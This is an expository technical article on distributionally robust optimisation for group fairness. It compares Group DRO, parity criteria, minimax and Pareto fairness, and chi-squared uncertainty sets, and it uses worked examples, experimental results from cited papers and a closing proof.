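# Distributionally robust optimisation for group fairness: uncertainty over groups compared with uncertainty over samples

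## What robust optimisation and group fairness each ask for

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing well when the probability distribution of the outcome is not known exactly. In machine learning, it means training a model to do well under the worst distribution in a stated set, rather than under the distribution of the training data. DRO came out of statistics, operations research and control theory, and its first uses had nothing to do with fairness. Group fairness is a family of conditions on how a model treats people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Roughly, the model should approve, flag or misjudge the members of each group at similar rates. DRO can be applied to groups by using a set of distributions that represent different population mixes, some with many members of a given group and some with few. A model that does well under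 every mix cannot do badly on any one group, but it may still treat the groups quite differently.

### Training on the average

Most models learn by minimising an average. A loss function scores each prediction, in the simplest case with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one (in practice a smooth stand-in, because a raw count of errors is hard to minimise). Training then looks for the parameters with the lowest mean score on the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write this as

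$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for a person's features, $y$ for the true label, $\ell$ for the loss, $\hat P$ for the training data with equal weight on every example, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average. Minimising the average loss over the training data is called empirical risk minimisation.

When people fall into groups, the average loss is a weighted sum of the groups' losses, $\sum_g p_g R_g(\theta)$, as Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*. Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data, and $R_g$ is its group risk, the model's average loss on members of that group. A group with a small share therefore gets little weight in the total.

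A model is tested on 100 people, 80 in group A and 20 in group B. It makes 8 errors in group A, a rate of 10%, and 6 in group B, a rate of 30%. The average error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points, and the worst group's error is 30%. If a small change to the parameters lowered group A's rate by one point and raised group B's by three, the average would fall by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training on the average would favour the change.

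Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term "representation disparity" for low overall loss combined with high loss in some small group. For example, a speech recogniser can have excellent overall accuracy but perform poorly on minority accents. They add that the disparity can grow over time, because badly served users leave and the next round of training data then contains even fewer examples from their group.

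Sagawa and colleagues give a clear example of the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. They trained an image classifier to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty strong enough to keep it from fitting every training image. On new images, the model was right 95.8% of the time on average but only 37.8% of the time for blond men, the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and sex. Blond men were also the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Even on those training images, the model's accuracy was only 40.4%.

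Medical models show milder versions of the same problem, which an average can hide. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its overall accuracy was 0.87. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by hospital records, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 subgroups found by a clustering algorithm. Part of the wider spread reflects how common the condition was in each subgroup, which varied from 8% to 61%.

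### The worst distribution in a set

DRO changes one thing in the training formula. In place of the single distribution $\hat P$ it puts the worst member of a set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ R_Q(\theta)$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set (many papers say "ambiguity set"), $Q$ is one distribution in it, $R_Q(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on data drawn from $Q$, and $\sup$ means the largest value that this average reaches, or approaches, as $Q$ ranges over the set. The formula can be read as a game in which the learner picks a model $\theta$ and an imagined adversary then picks the $Q$ on which that model does worst. Knowing this, the learner picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the adversary's step, the inner part of the formula, "nature's subproblem" in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

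DRO is much older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for using it. First, a decision tuned to a finite sample tends to perform better on that sample than on new data, even when both come from the same distribution. Second, the distribution sometimes differs, because the people a deployed model is used on are not distributed like the people in the training set. Machine learning researchers adopted DRO mainly for this second problem, which they call distribution shift. Konti and colleagues describe a hospital case in which the mix of patients in the training data depends on which combinations of tests doctors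 ordered, and clinical practice changes.

The modeller decides how much shift to guard against by choosing $\mathcal{Q}$, and this choice requires most of the judgement in a DRO method. A common choice is a ball of radius $r$, which contains every distribution within distance $r$ of a reference distribution, under a chosen measure of distance. If the reference is the training data and $r=0$, the ball contains only the training distribution, and DRO reduces to minimising the average training loss. As $r$ grows, the adversary can choose from more distributions, and the model gives up some average performance to guard against shifts that may never occur. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general set leads to pessimistic models, which are optimised for implausible distributions.

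Sets differ in size, but for fairness it matters more what the adversary may alter.

- It may alter the weights of whole groups and leave the people within each group as they are, as in Group DRO, which allows every mixture of the groups.
- It may alter the weight of each individual sample, as in a chi-squared ball around the training data, which limits the squared relative change in the weights.
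- It may alter the samples themselves, as in a Wasserstein ball, where changing a person's features or label costs more the further the record moves.

Group weights show most clearly why robust optimisation appeals to fairness researchers. In the 100-person example, the adversary can put all the weight on group B, so the objective becomes 30% instead of 14% and group B's small share of the data no longer matters. The same formula addresses the concern that the model may one day serve a population made up mostly of group B, which is a matter of shift, and the concern that group B should not fare badly merely because it is small, which is a matter of justice.

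### What parity means

Fairness researchers have usually started elsewhere, with conditions on the model's predictions. Write $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true label and $A$ for the group. Demographic parity holds when the prediction is independent of the group. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Demographic parity does not depend on the true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when data on the second group are scarce. Second, if the groups repay their loans at different rates, even a perfect predictor violates it.

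Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people with the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, and a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Equal opportunity applies only to cases with $y=1$, so it requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but the condition does not limit how the model treats people who would default.

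For problems with several classes or several groups, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, use the conditional accuracy gap, abbreviated DCA:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DCA}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\ \max_{a,a'}\ \bigl|P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a',Y=y)\bigr|$$

The DCA is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups on members of a class $y$, averaged over the $|\mathcal{Y}|$ classes. With two classes, it is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. The X-ray model shows why it helps to compare accuracy class by class. It caught 60% (±6 points) of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and 43% among white patients. It correctly cleared 89% of the images without an enlarged heart for Black patients and 94% for white patients. The class gaps are 17 and 5 points, so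 the DCA for this pair of groups is 11 points. Overall accuracy differs by only 4 points, at 83% for Black patients and 87% for white patients.

These criteria can disagree about the same model. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), which stated the condition of equal accuracy within each class that underlies the DCA, illustrates this with invented parole figures. Half of 1,000 women and a third of 1,500 men succeed on parole. In both groups, a predictor misjudges 40% of those who succeed and 40% of those who fail, so equalised odds holds. Yet it predicts success for 50% of the women and 47% of the men, and its predictions of failure are wrong for 40% of the women who receive them but only 25% of the men. When the groups' true rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no tuning can equalise both a model's error rates within each true class and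 the reliability of its predictions. Readers therefore learn little from a "parity gap" unless they know which rate it compares.

The parole example also shows a limit of DRO. Both groups have an error rate of 40%, so if the loss counts errors, the average loss is 40% under every mixture of men and women. An adversary that chooses the group weights therefore cannot increase the loss, and the three-point gap in predicted success remains.

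Still, demographic parity can be expressed in terms of group weights. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, imagine a model that gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall positive rate is $0.8-0.4\pi$. As $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. This change of 0.4 is the demographic parity gap, so parity holds when the rate does not depend on $\pi$.

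The same arithmetic works for errors. In the 100-person example, if $\pi$ is group B's share, the average error in per cent is $10+20\pi$. Training on the average minimises the height of this line at $\pi=0.2$, which is 14 here. Parity of error rates requires the line's slope to be zero. DRO over all group weights minimises the line's highest point, which is 30 here, at $\pi=1$. Equal error rates can therefore both be high, and a model with low error in both groups can still violate parity.

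### Equal outcomes, or the best outcome for the worst-off

Parity means that the groups have equal rates of whatever kind matters. Minimax fairness means making the worst-off group's error as low as possible, whether or not the groups' errors end up equal. Hashimoto and colleagues connect minimax fairness to John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how well its worst-off group fares. They treat predictive accuracy as the good to be shared out.

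Helping the worst-off group usually narrows the gap between groups, so the same changes often serve both aims at first. Three variations on the 100-person example show where the aims diverge.

| Model | Errors in A (of 80) | Errors in B (of 20) | Average error | Gap | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 (10%) | 6 (30%) | 14% | 20 points | 30% |
| Two errors shifted to A | 10 (12.5%) | 4 (20%) | 14% | 7.5 points | 20% |
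| Better for both | 4 (5%) | 5 (25%) | 9% | 20 points | 25% |
| Levelled down | 24 (30%) | 6 (30%) | 30% | 0 points | 30% |

The first two models have the same average error, but both fairness aims favour the second. The third improves on the original for everyone but leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. The fourth equalises the groups' error rates by making 16 more mistakes about group A, without helping anyone in group B.

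Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this last move levelling down and argue that it can rarely be justified, least of all in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, show that the problem is general. Suppose a model gives every group the same error rate $e$. A minimax model makes the worst group's error as low as the class of models allows, so it gives no group an error above $e$. If the two models' error rates differ, parity has raised the error for at least one group and lowered it for none. The argument is sound, but it concerns error rates and doesn't directly apply to demographic parity, which is a condition on decisions.

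Demographic parity can also leave both groups worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a medical treatment that benefits only patients whose chance of needing it is at least one half. A smaller share of minority patients reach that threshold. Equalising treatment rates then means treating some minority patients whom the treatment would harm, or withholding it from some majority patients whom it would help.

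One difficulty with minimax fairness is deciding which group is worst off. Group DRO compares raw losses, but Konti and colleagues object that a group may have a high loss because its features carry little information, in which case giving it more weight does not help. They instead minimise the largest gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, applied this criterion to income predictions for workers in North Dakota, where non-white workers stood to gain about ten times as much from a good model as white workers did. Non-white workers got 82% of their possible gain, but white workers were worse off than if the model had predicted the same average income for everyone. When Han and colleagues instead maximised the smallest share of its possible gain that any group received, each group got 57%.

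## The worst mixture of groups: Group DRO and why it need not equalise them

Group DRO lets the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of people within group $g$, and let $q=(q_1,\dots,q_m)$ be weights for the $m$ groups, none of them negative and all adding up to one. The uncertainty set contains every distribution $\sum_g q_g P_g$, and the training problem is

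$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(\theta)$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the set of all such weightings. For a fixed model, the sum is a weighted average of the group risks. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and the adversary reaches that term by giving the worst group a weight of one. Hence

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g} q_g R_g(\theta)=\max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)$$

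Guarding against the worst mixture is therefore the same problem as minimax fairness, if the loss measures what matters to the groups. The set of mixtures is wide, since it includes populations with only one group. But the adversary chooses only $m-1$ numbers, which is why Sagawa and colleagues preferred this set to a ball around the training data. Their method requires each person's group label during training but not when the model is in use.

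### The training loop

An obvious way to train would be to find the worst group at every step and work on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a running weight for each group and changes the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
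3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters by one gradient step, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

The third step is an exponentiated-gradient update. In the 100-person example, suppose that both groups start with a weight of 0.5, that the loss is the error rate, that $\eta_q=1$, and that both weights are updated in every round. Group A's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.1}\approx 1.11$ and group B's by $e^{0.3}\approx 1.35$. After rescaling, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If the error rates stayed the same for ten rounds, B's weight would reach 0.88, but normally the model improves on B as B's weight grows. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. If B's loss never falls to A's, B's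 weight keeps growing towards one.

For convex losses, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the remaining error takes about four times as many steps. The guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. Group DRO needs less than 5% more computation than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

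### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on the celebrity photographs and two other datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradicting pairs, so a model can learn to predict contradiction from those words rather than from the sentences' meaning. In all three datasets, a group is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

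With standard settings, Group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets, because a large network can fit nearly every training example in every group. All the training risks, including the largest, are then close to zero, so the adversary has no group with a high training risk to put weight on. The rare groups still do badly on new images because the network has fitted their few training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

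Regularisation, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, changed the result. Sagawa and colleagues tried penalising large parameters up to 10,000 times more strongly than usual, and also tried stopping training early.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Worst-group test accuracy, average-loss training | Worst-group test accuracy, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
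| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity photographs | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Celebrity photographs | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Celebrity photographs | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A network that cannot fit all its training examples must get some wrong, and the training objective affects which ones. With average-loss training, the errors fall on the rare group, which is why regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. Group DRO protects the rare group but reduces average accuracy by at most about three points.

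Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the smallest group's accuracy fell by 15.4 points and the largest group's by 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on the celebrity photographs.

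Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with a fixed weighting that samples every group equally often. Equal sampling came within six points of Group DRO on the two image datasets but reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI, against 77.7%. They also proved that in convex problems the Group DRO model is one of the best solutions under some fixed weighting, although finding that weighting requires solving the robust problem first. In non-convex problems, such a weighting may not exist.

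Later work found a smaller advantage for Group DRO. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared it with simple ways of balancing the data, on the same three datasets and a fourth made up of online comments. Each method was run five times on each of 50 random settings. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for average-loss training, 78.8% after cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, and 80.5% for Group DRO. Nearly all of Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, where it was 8.4 points ahead of the next best method. Cutting the groups down was about seven times faster.

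The same experiments showed how much depends on tuning. Average-loss training reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst group of celebrity photographs, compared with 47.8% for Sagawa and colleagues' own tuned version. Group DRO lost 14.9 points when Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings without group labels in the validation data. Group labels therefore matter at least as much for choosing a model as for training it.

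### With two groups, a parity penalty of fixed strength

For two groups, the larger risk can be split into a mean and a gap:

$$\max(R_A,R_B)=\frac{R_A+R_B}{2}+\frac{|R_A-R_B|}{2}$$

When $R_B$ is larger, for example, the right-hand side is $(R_A+R_B+R_B-R_A)/2 = R_B$. In the 100-person example, the mean of the two error rates is 20% and half the gap is 10 points, so the sum is 30%. The mean is 20% rather than 14% because it weights the two groups equally, although A is four times as large.

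With two groups, Group DRO minimises the mean group risk plus a parity penalty that is always half the gap between the groups' risks. Shifting two errors from B to A, as in the first section, gives error rates of 12.5% and 20%. The mean falls to 16.25% and half the gap to 3.75 points, so the objective drops from 30% to 20%. The model that improved both groups by five points also lowers the objective, to 15% + 10% = 25%, but leaves the gap unchanged.

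At a coefficient of one half, the better-off group's error rate does not affect the objective. If A's error rate rises from 10% to 12%, the mean rises by one point and half the gap falls by one point. Group DRO therefore neither rewards nor penalises levelling down, whereas a smaller coefficient would penalise it and a larger one would reward it.

The penalty depends only on the gap in average loss, not on approval rates, so it is not designed to produce demographic parity. With three or more groups, the largest risk is the mean plus the worst group's distance above the mean, and gaps among the other groups have no separate effect. For example, risks of 30%, 29% and 0% score the same as risks of 30%, 10% and 10%.

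### When the solution equalises the groups

With two groups, a minimax solution either equalises the risks or leaves the worse-off group at the lowest risk any available model can give it. Suppose a model has the lowest possible worst-group risk, but B's risk is still higher than A's. If another model in the class were better for B, using it for a small random share of decisions would lower B's risk slightly and hardly change A's. The larger of the two risks would then fall, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as low as possible. The argument holds only if models can be mixed at random, or if the problem is convex, so that blending two models has a similar effect.

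In the 100-person example, suppose that each point taken off B's error rate adds one point to A's. The two rates meet at 20%, and Group DRO stops there. But suppose instead that B's features carry so little information that no model can get B's error rate below 24%. Group DRO then takes B down to 24% and A up to 16%, leaving an eight-point gap that only more errors in group A could close.

Group DRO lowers B's error rate no matter how much A's rises, as long as B's rate is still the higher. If each one-point drop in B's rate raised A's by three points, the rates would meet at 25%. A would then have 20 errors instead of 8 so that B could have 5 instead of 6. Anyone who finds that excessive wants a weaker criterion than minimax fairness.

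Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, worked out where the lowest achievable risk comes from. For cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model $h$, the risk of group $g$ under a best model for any given group weights is

$$R_g = H(Y\mid X,g)+\mathbb{E}_{X\mid g}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid X,g)\,\|\,h(X)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

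The term $H(Y\mid X,g)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when both the features and the group are known, and no model can remove it. The other term measures how far the model's prediction $h(X)$ lies from the true probabilities for that group. This gap arises when people with the same features get the same prediction even though their outcome probabilities differ between groups.

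Group weights can affect only the error that comes from sharing a prediction across groups. Suppose applicants with identical files repay with probability 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and such files are equally common in both groups. With equal group weights, the best shared prediction is 0.6. If B's weight is 0.9, the best prediction is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, close to B's true rate. If applicants with identical files were equally likely to repay in both groups, or if the features revealed each applicant's group, every group would be at its lowest risk under any positive weights. Any remaining gap would reflect a difference in how predictable the groups are.

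Income data from the US census come close to this case. With ordinary logistic regression, Martinez and colleagues predicted income correctly for 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. With their minimax version, the figures were 91.9% and 81.0%. The gap narrowed by only about one point, and better features would probably help men more than reweighting the groups.

This also suggests that ordinary training may sometimes be good enough for the worst-off group. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved that this is true when the features reveal the group and the model class is flexible enough to combine a separate predictor for each group. If the model with the lowest average loss were not the best available for some group, one could use that group's best predictor for its members and leave the other predictions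 unchanged. This would lower the average loss, which is impossible because the model already has the lowest.

Singh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on 36 combinations of tabular data and demographic grouping, using five types of model. On held-out data, their tests supported the claim that average-loss training was less than one percentage point behind in worst-group accuracy for all five types. Their setup somewhat favoured this result, because they gave every model the group as a feature. Minimax training also did surprisingly badly with neural networks, which they attributed to the difficulty of the optimisation. Their theorem does not cover groups built from the labels when the features do not reveal the group. Group DRO has shown its largest gains on rare combinations of label and attribute, as in Waterbirds.

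### Minimax models against equal-error models

A minimax model gives no group a higher error than any equal-error model from the same class, by the argument of Diana and colleagues in the first section. Martinez and colleagues add that anyone who must have equality can start from the minimax model and raise every other group's risk to the worst group's. No equal-risk model in the class does better. Minimax fairness is harder to audit than equality, though. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that one can check equality from the actual outcomes alone, while a maximin claim requires a comparison with feasible outcomes that did not occur.

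Diana and colleagues' algorithm, MinimaxFair, is a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator starts with weights equal to the groups' population shares. In each round, the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its error times a step size. For each decision, the final predictor uses a model drawn at random from all the rounds. With $K$ groups, $\ln K/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds are enough to bring the worst group's error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For four groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds. Sagawa and colleagues' loop takes only one gradient step at a time, which makes it practical for large networks.

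The guarantee depends on the learner solving each weighted problem exactly. That is possible for linear regression, but for classification errors the algorithm is a heuristic. Equal-error methods may also need negative weights, which improve the objective when the model makes more mistakes on a group and destroy the convexity that makes linear regression easy to solve.

On arrest records from Broward County, Florida, Diana and colleagues predicted reoffending within two years, with groups for race and for sex. The largest group error was about 0.325 under the minimax model, and other groups had errors as low as 0.295. An equal-error method gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39. Diana and colleagues explain that the only way to equalise the errors in this case was to use a model that did worse on every group, although in principle errors can be equalised by raising the other groups to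 0.325 and leaving the worst-off group unchanged. These are training errors, so they measure what the optimisation achieved and not how the models would do on new cases.

A bike-rental dataset with the four seasons as groups gave a cleaner comparison. The equal-error model had higher errors than the minimax model for autumn and winter, and the same errors for spring and summer. On data about American communities, the minimax model nearly equalised the errors of three groups and had a slightly lower error for white communities.

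The minimax aim can become trivial if the rate is badly chosen. A model that never predicts reoffending has no false positives in any group, so it achieves the lowest possible worst-group false positive rate. Diana and colleagues therefore also offer a relaxed version, which minimises the overall error while keeping every group's rate below a chosen limit. On the arrest records, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Lowering that rate to 0.05 raised the overall error to 0.39, and lowering it to zero raised the error to 0.44. Unlike plain Group DRO, the relaxed version lets the user choose how much overall error to accept in exchange for a lower rate in the worst-off group.

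### Settling ties among the other groups

The minimax objective depends only on the worst-off group's error. In the example where B's error cannot go below 24%, a model with 16% error in A and one with 24% error in A have the same worst-group error. Martinez and colleagues rule out the second model by requiring Pareto optimality, meaning that no other model in the class is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Among the Pareto-optimal models, they choose one with the lowest worst-group risk.

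If a Pareto-optimal model has equal risks for all groups, it is also a minimax model. Any model with a lower worst-group risk would be better for every group, so the equal-risk model would not be Pareto-optimal. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* and *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) both prove this. With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest risk gap is always minimax. With three, it may not be. For example, changing the risks from 10%, 20% and 30% to 25%, 15% and 32% narrows the widest gap from 20 to 17 points but raises the worst-off group's risk.

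Martinez and colleagues find their model by training with one set of group weights, shifting weight towards the groups whose risk is at or above the lowest worst-group risk reached so far, and training again. They used this method to predict deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived, and the groups ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the data.

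| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax Pareto, then adjusted for equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Worst-group training accounted for most of the reduction in the accuracy gap between groups here, but it lowered average accuracy by 13 points. The adjustment for equal accuracy narrowed the gap further without helping the worst-off group.

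Pareto optimality still leaves choices open when there are three or more groups. Suppose two models both have a worst-group error of 30%, and the other two groups have errors of 8% and 25% under the first model and 20% and 15% under the second. If the groups are equally large, the first model has the lower overall error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, would choose the second. Their rule minimises the highest group error, then the second-highest among the models that remain, and so on.

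Small estimation mistakes can greatly change the group errors this rule accepts. Take one model with group errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another with errors of $0.5+2\alpha$, 0 and 0.5, where $\alpha$ is tiny. Only the first model achieves the lowest possible worst-group error. If an estimation mistake puts that minimum at $0.5+\alpha$, an equal random mixture of the two models becomes acceptable, with errors of $0.5+\alpha$, 0.25 and 0.25. The second-highest error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the third-highest rises from 0 to 0.25. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* therefore defines approximate fairness to allow for such mistakes, and its algorithms limit the sums of group errors instead of each ranked error separately.

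In some problems, minimax solutions cannot tie. Han and colleagues show that, for their criterion of relative improvement, the minimax and lexicographic solutions coincide when the loss is strictly convex. If two different models tied, blending them would give every group a better result than the average of the two, so the blend would beat both for the worst-off group. This guarantee does not extend to large neural networks.

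### Worst-group training in recent use

Worst-group training has also been applied to language models. Preference training teaches a model to favour whichever of two answers people preferred. If those people belong to groups with different preferences, the average loss favours the largest group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) replaces that average with the worst group's loss and uses almost the same training loop as Sagawa and colleagues, with preference pairs in place of labelled examples. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) sets out the same objective for questions about European financial regulation. *TPO* (2026) adds uncertainty over the prompts and over which answer people prefer.

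*FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for diagnosing stroke, uses Group DRO over 12 subgroups, and the gap between them fell from 12.8% to 2.3% over 500 passes through the training data. This is weak evidence for Group DRO, because ordinary training might also have narrowed the gap.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification via KL-Regularised Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2026) describes a more informative experiment on CT scans. It used eight groups, one for each combination of sex and diagnosis, and a penalty that pulled the group weights towards equality. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the average score was 0.815 and the gap between men and women was 0.013. The rarest group, women with squamous cell cancer, scored 0.636, against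 0.462 under a standard method of handling rare classes. With a strength of 1.0, men scored 0.852 and women 0.721, a gap ten times as large. Parity between the sexes therefore depended heavily on the penalty strength, and also on groups fine enough to count the rare cases separately.

The most direct comparison comes from Konti and colleagues, who predicted cardiovascular disease among 17,005 American adults, grouped by how much of a health survey each person had completed. On the features that all the groups shared, Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5% and lowered its loss from 0.551 to 0.523, but the accuracy gap between groups hardly changed, going from 5.9 to 5.8 points.

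They also predicted heart disease for 920 patients at four hospitals. Group DRO, trained on the shared features, gave a worst-hospital accuracy of 65.9% and a gap of 11.4 points. A separate model for each hospital, trained on everything that hospital recorded, gave 74.8% and a gap of 18.7 points. The separate models are therefore better under minimax fairness, because their worst-hospital accuracy is higher, but Group DRO is better under parity because its gap is smaller.

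Konti and colleagues' own method weights each group by how far its loss is from its achievable loss, which they estimate by cross-validation within the group. On a version of the survey data that they designed to make the groups' achievable losses differ more, the method had the lowest worst-group loss of the methods tested. It did worse on the hospitals when no two of them shared a feature. For the Swiss hospital, with 123 patients, a safety margin lowered the estimated achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027, so the group seemed to have far more room for improvement than it probably did.

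## A chi-squared ball over group weights: how the worst case becomes a penalty on gaps

With two groups, Group DRO fixes the parity penalty at half the gap between the risks. A chi-squared ball over the group weights makes the strength of the penalty adjustable. Start from equal weights of $1/m$ on each of $m$ groups, and let the adversary move away from them only up to a radius $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{Q}_\rho=\Bigl\{q:\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1,\quad \frac1m\sum_{g=1}^m (m\,q_g-1)^2\le\rho\Bigr\}$$

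The quantity $mq_g-1$ is the relative change in group $g$'s weight, and the radius limits the average of its square. For example, with two groups and $\rho=0.25$, the adversary can raise one weight by half, to 0.75, and lower the other by half, to 0.25. The definition allows negative weights if the radius is large enough, and a weighting with a negative weight does not describe any possible population.

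For any model, the worst case over this set is

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\rho}\ \sum_g q_g R_g=\bar R+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(R)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(R)=\frac1m\sum_g (R_g-\bar R)^2$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the group risks, with every group weighted equally regardless of size. The objective is therefore this mean plus a penalty on the spread of the group risks. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, proved this for training data from several domains, such as different research centres, and Jung and colleagues later applied it to demographic groups. Xie and colleagues write the radius as $\rho/m$, so their $\rho$ is $m$ times the one used here.

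### The proof

Let $v_g=q_g-1/m$ be the change in group $g$'s weight. The weights add up to one, so the changes add up to zero, and the chi-squared constraint becomes $\sum_g v_g^2\le\rho/m$.

1. Separate the equal weights from the changes: $\sum_g q_gR_g=\bar R+\sum_g v_gR_g$.
2. Subtract $\bar R$ from every risk in the last sum. This alters nothing, because the changes add up to zero: $\sum_g v_gR_g=\sum_g v_g(R_g-\bar R)$.
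3. Apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the two lengths: $\sum_g v_g(R_g-\bar R)\le\sqrt{\sum_g v_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g (R_g-\bar R)^2}$.
4. The first root is at most $\sqrt{\rho/m}$ and the second equals $\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, so their product is at most $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$. No weighting in the ball can exceed the formula.
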